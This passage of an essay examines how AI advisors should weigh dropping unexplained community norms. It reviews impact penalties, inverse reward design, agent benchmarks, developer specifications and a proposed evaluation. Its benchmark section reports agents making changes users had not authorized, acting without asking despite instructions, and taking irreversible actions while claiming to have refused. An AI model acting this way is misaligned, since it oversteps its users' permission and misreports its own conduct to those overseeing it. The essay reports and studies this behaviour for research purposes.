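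Attainable utility preservation is a more refined penalty. It lists other goals the system might have had and penalizes actions that change how well the system could achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

score = R − λ × (penalty ÷ scale)

R is the reward the designer specified, and λ sets how cautious the system is. The penalty adds up the changes in the other goals, compared with doing nothing, and the scale turns the total into a proportion.

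Suppose one of the other goals is a good catch in ten years. If the advisor predicts that ending the rest days would cut that catch from 10 to 6, the penalty rises by 4. If the advisor has no information about spawning, it predicts no cut and adds no penalty. The method can protect outcomes that the designer forgot to mention, but only if the advisor can predict the effect on them, which it can't do when the norm's function is hidden.

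Overman and Bayati adjust λ as results come in, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after a safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at a chosen target. This works when harm appears immediately, as in their tests on code and text-based games. With norms, an advisor could recommend dozens of removals before the first harm appeared. Each removal would count as safe in the meantime, so λ would fall and the system would become less cautious even if the removals were harmful.

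*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that such penalties apply only to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because they require a system to observe the full state of the world. An advisor cannot meet that requirement in a village.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an AI system that treats the goal it is given as possibly wrong. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her instructions on maps of dirt and grass and doesn't think about lava, but the robot then encounters a map that has lava on it.

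A robot that takes Alice's instructions literally may drive straight through the lava. The researchers' robot considers how she came to write them. On her test maps, a goal that penalized lava would have produced exactly the same behavior as one that ignored it, so her failure to mention lava is no evidence that she doesn't mind the robot crossing it. The robot samples goals that fit what she wrote, judges each route by the sampled goal under which it does worst, and goes around the lava.

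The fishing manager also set the goal of raising the catch having only ever known the fishery with the rest days in force. A manager who cared deeply about young fish might have given the same instruction as one who didn't care at all, because neither had any reason to think the fish were at risk. The advisor should therefore not assume that "raise the catch" fully describes what the manager would want once the rest days are gone.

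Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot this cautious also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. An advisor built the same way might advise the clan against letting its daughters leave because the elders had never considered it. The researchers expect that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

Asking the manager questions can help the advisor learn what the manager wants, but not what the norm does. The manager can say at once that young fish matter, but that answer won't bring either of them closer to knowing whether the rest days protect young fish.

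### Work on AI agents since 2025

Most of the recent work concerns language models that act through software, for example by sending email or editing files. It addresses narrower questions, such as whether the user permitted an action and whether anyone can undo it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks designed to catch an over-eager assistant. In one, the user asks the assistant to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but two emails have that subject. The models made a change the user had not authorized in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. They did so even in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although their instructions told them to ask.

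The benchmark measures whether an agent does only what it is permitted to do, not whether its actions cause harm. If a manager tells an agent to delete the rest days from the cooperative's calendar, the agent gets a perfect score for deleting them and changing nothing else.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classes of reversibility for agents' actions, and *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible an action is before an agent takes it. The score depends on how the action was annotated. The table simplifies POLAR's scoring and adds a norm that might fit each case.

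| How the action can be reversed | Score | A similar case among norms |
|---|---|---|
| Another action exactly reverses it | Full | A suspended reporting rule, if the department kept collecting the data |
| Another action partly makes up for it | Full, less the share lost | A restored report with years missing from its figures |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | Full while it holds, then zero | A craft that someone still alive can teach |
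| It uses something up, or affects outsiders | Zero | A fish stock that has collapsed |

A builder could borrow this scheme, but would have to do the annotating. An annotator who doesn't know what a norm does can judge whether a village could revive the practice, but not whether the village could repair the damage done while the norm was gone.

Evidence requirements have also shown promise. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents often undid correct work when a user wrongly accused them of a mistake. A rule requiring agents to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work cut the over-correction score from 41.9 to 13.2. The score fell to 11.9 with a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed again.

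A complaint about a norm can resemble such an accusation, and an advisor that gives in to every complaint will recommend removing many useful norms. But the work in those tests was known to be correct, while most norms are unverified. Requiring proof that a norm is useless before removing it would therefore keep harmful norms too. The evidence required should depend on the possible loss, as it does under the threshold formula.

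*Cortex* (2026) comes closest to removing norms. It manages the written rules that a coding agent follows, and deletes a rule only if the agent does measurably no worse without it. In one pass with few repeats, it flagged two of four items as removable, but *Cortex* warns that such a pass "cannot tell a small effect from none". Software is an easy case because a program can run the same task again with and without a rule, yet even there a short trial can fail to detect that a rule is useful.

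### What the developers' documents ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, partly because rules can go wrong "when followed rigidly in circumstances where they don't actually serve their goal". An advisor can't check whether an unexplained norm serves its goal, because nobody knows what the goal is.

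Anthropic also says that clear rules and procedures make more sense when errors would be severe enough that people need to predict and check what the model does, or when individual judgment may not be reliable enough. Advice to drop an unexplained norm can meet both conditions, since the loss may be permanent and the advisor doesn't know the norm's function. So there is a good case, by Anthropic's own criteria, for a fixed procedure here, even in a model that otherwise relies on judgment.

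OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that the new version adds defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from earlier that year, says a model with incomplete instructions should fill in the details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". In a version since replaced, OpenAI (2025) also wanted models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

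A developer can foresee that some of a thousand removals will be mistakes, even though nobody can foresee the loss of a particular hidden function. "Foreseeable consequences" could therefore cover hidden functions if the developer considers the advice given to all its users together. The default on social norms helps less because it seems to concern the model's own behavior, and a model can be polite while advising a village to abolish a custom.

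Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An unexplained norm that might be useful, useless or cruel would be a good example of a difficult case.

A document written for the whole world can't list every community's norms. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose letting communities customize AI systems and having many bodies govern them, instead of aligning every system with one set of values. They argue that people find it hard to tell important rules from "silly" ones, partly because their neighbors punish violations of both alike. Local control would also reduce the risk of one advisor giving everyone the same bad advice. But somebody has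 to speak for each community, and in the clan that would probably be the elders.

### What a recommendation should contain

An advisor that recommends dropping or keeping an unexplained norm should show enough of its reasoning for someone else to check it. A full recommendation about the rest days might look like this.

| Entry | The rest days |
|---|---|
| Suspected function | They may protect fish that gather to spawn around the new moon. If so, fish caught on those days should carry more eggs. Three months of samples showed no difference. |
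| What was searched | Interviews with the crews, records of injuries, fuel and nets, and catches at a cooperative that dropped the custom five years ago. The search would find a real function perhaps 60% of the time, and is weakest on slow effects. |
| Probability of a hidden function | About 15%. It could be anywhere from 4% to 26%, depending on how good the search was. |
| Size of the loss | About 20 times the gain from the extra fishing. |
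| Reversibility | A vote can restore the rest days. The reef could take decades to recover. |
| Who was not consulted | The other two cooperatives on the reef. They said which days they keep, but nobody asked whether they would accept the risk. |
| Recommendation | Keep the days for now. Count the young fish at the cooperative that dropped them, and decide in two years. |

The entry on who was not consulted is easy to leave out, but it may be the most useful. The advisor usually knows whom it has heard from, even though it can't know what the missing people would have said. For the clan's rule, an accurate entry would list the daughters, and a reader would see that the estimate of the rule's harm can't be relied on.

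A language model can fill in such a form fluently without investigating anything. Each entry should therefore contain something a person can check, such as the name of a record, the date of an interview or a prediction that could turn out wrong. The advisor should also answer both whether to remove the norm and whether to keep it, since the wording of the question can tip its advice toward action or inaction.

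Some of the checking can be automated. In *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Chen and Cheng (2026) treat the language model that writes their code as permanently unreliable and use programs to reject work that breaks the project's rules. The model cannot change those rules on its own. A program could similarly block a recommendation with a missing entry. It could confirm that an interview record exists, but not that the interviewer asked the right questions. Chen and Cheng similarly leave people to judge whether a specification suits the world it is for, because their checks can't establish that.

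How detailed the form is should depend on what is at stake. A rule about newspaper racks needs only one line if the city has no newspaper racks. If every trivial rule required the full form, officials would either stop reading the forms or stop removing useless rules.

### A proposed test

No published benchmark appears to test how advisors handle unexplained norms. *AgentAbstain* (2026) comes close. It tests whether agents recognize when they should not act, and it also counts refusing too much as a failure. It checks what the agent did as well as what it said, because some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An advisor can similarly recommend removing a norm and then add a paragraph of caveats, so a test should score the recommendation and ignore the caveats.

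One proposed test, which nobody has run, would use 200 historical norms with names and places disguised. Half had a function that people discovered later, and half had none, including some that did serious harm. For each norm, the advisor receives a file with only what people could have known at the time. It can ask for further records, though only some of these exist. It then recommends keeping or dropping the norm and gives a probability that the norm has a hidden function.

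Scoring both errors prevents an advisor from doing well through caution or boldness alone.

| Advisor | Useful norms dropped, out of 100 | Useless norms kept, out of 100 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Drops everything | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Moderately good | 20 | 30 | 25% |

The average score can overstate an advisor's usefulness, because real norms are not split evenly between useful and useless. Suppose there are 800 customs like those on the manager's coast, of which 100 are useful and 700 are not. Count keeping a useless custom as a loss of 1 and dropping a useful one as a loss of 20. The moderately good advisor drops 20 useful customs and keeps 210 useless ones, for a total loss of 610. Keeping every custom would give a loss of 700. An advisor that is right three-quarters of the time on the test would therefore be only slightly better than no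 advisor, so a buyer should recalculate the score for their own mix of norms and losses.

The advisor also has to be told that half the norms in the test are useful. Evidence that triples the odds that a norm is useful gives a probability of 75% when half of norms are useful, but only 30% when one in eight is. An advisor that isn't told this would lose marks for having sensible expectations about real customs.

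Testers should score a recommendation to study a norm further as a recommendation to keep it, unless the advisor names a measurement that would show whether the norm should stay. Otherwise an advisor could avoid every error by always asking for more time.

Finding the cases would be the hardest part, because people can show that a norm had a function but can rarely prove that one had none. The best candidates are norms that many places dropped long ago while keeping good records of health and income. Even with 100 cases of each type, a measured error rate of 20% would be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

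#### Cases that the model already knows

Manioc processing would be a poor test case. A model trained on Henrich's account of the Tukanoan women will recommend keeping their method, which won't show how it handles practices absent from its training data. Calling the root "velka" and moving the village to an invented island won't help much, because the sequence of steps still identifies the story.

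To check for this kind of contamination, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports how common its four obscure languages are in public code and how far short sequences overlap. That method can detect copied text, but it can miss a well-disguised case, which shares few phrases with its source. The testers should also ask the model which historical practice each file resembles, and set aside every case whose source it names.

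A stronger check would add a second version of the manioc file. The women follow the same steps in it, but laboratory results show that the raw root contains no cyanide, and the village next door has eaten it boiled for a century without illness. An advisor that reads the evidence will treat the two files differently, while one that relies on memory will recommend keeping the practice in both.

Testers could also use unpublished cases from archives and fieldwork, and compare an advisor's results on these with its results on famous norms. If it is right about 90% of the famous norms and 60% of the unpublished ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will do on a village custom. In simulated societies, testers would know for certain which rules work because they decide that themselves, though advisors that do well in a simulation may not do well elsewhere.

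### Would a more capable advisor need these rules?

Some people will expect this problem to disappear as advisors become more capable. On this view, a sufficiently capable advisor would know more chemistry, biology and history than any committee. It could read every account of fishing customs, notice that rest days cluster on certain kinds of reef, and work out why. Making it fill in forms and wait for fish counts would only delay good advice, much as making a skilled doctor follow a novice's checklist might.

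There is much truth in this. A very capable advisor could learn more from old records, think of more explanations and design better trials than a person could.

But reasoning can't replace an observation that nobody has made. If every boat on a reef has always kept the rest days, the catch records are equally likely whether the days protect the fish or do nothing, so the records should not change anyone's estimate, however clever they are. The vase that Alice never walked past presents the same difficulty, and researchers also met it with the Fijian taboos. A very capable advisor would recognize this and ask for a comparison, which is most of what the rules already require.

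Chen and Cheng similarly argue that a better model is more likely to write good code, but that better odds "do not establish that any particular generated system fits its context". They also find that models drift toward mainstream practice and away from a project's own conventions. An advisor with the same tendency could give excellent advice on average and still be wrong about an unusual village.

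A more capable advisor doesn't make losses easier to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) shows that when instructions change partway through a task, a better model or prompt cannot make what the agent has already done easier to undo. Only different tools can, such as ones that allow an exact undo or leave the irreversible steps until last. Similarly, a community can suspend a rule instead of repealing it, or pay a few people to keep a practice alive, but it has to arrange this before it acts on the advice.

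The rules should still be relaxed for an advisor that is proven to be more capable. If an advisor could find 90% of real functions instead of the manager's 60%, a failed search would leave about a 4% chance that the rest days have a function. Because that is just below the 4.8% threshold, the manager should then drop the rest days. The advisor's builders would have to demonstrate the 90% rate on cases new to it, including many with slow functions.
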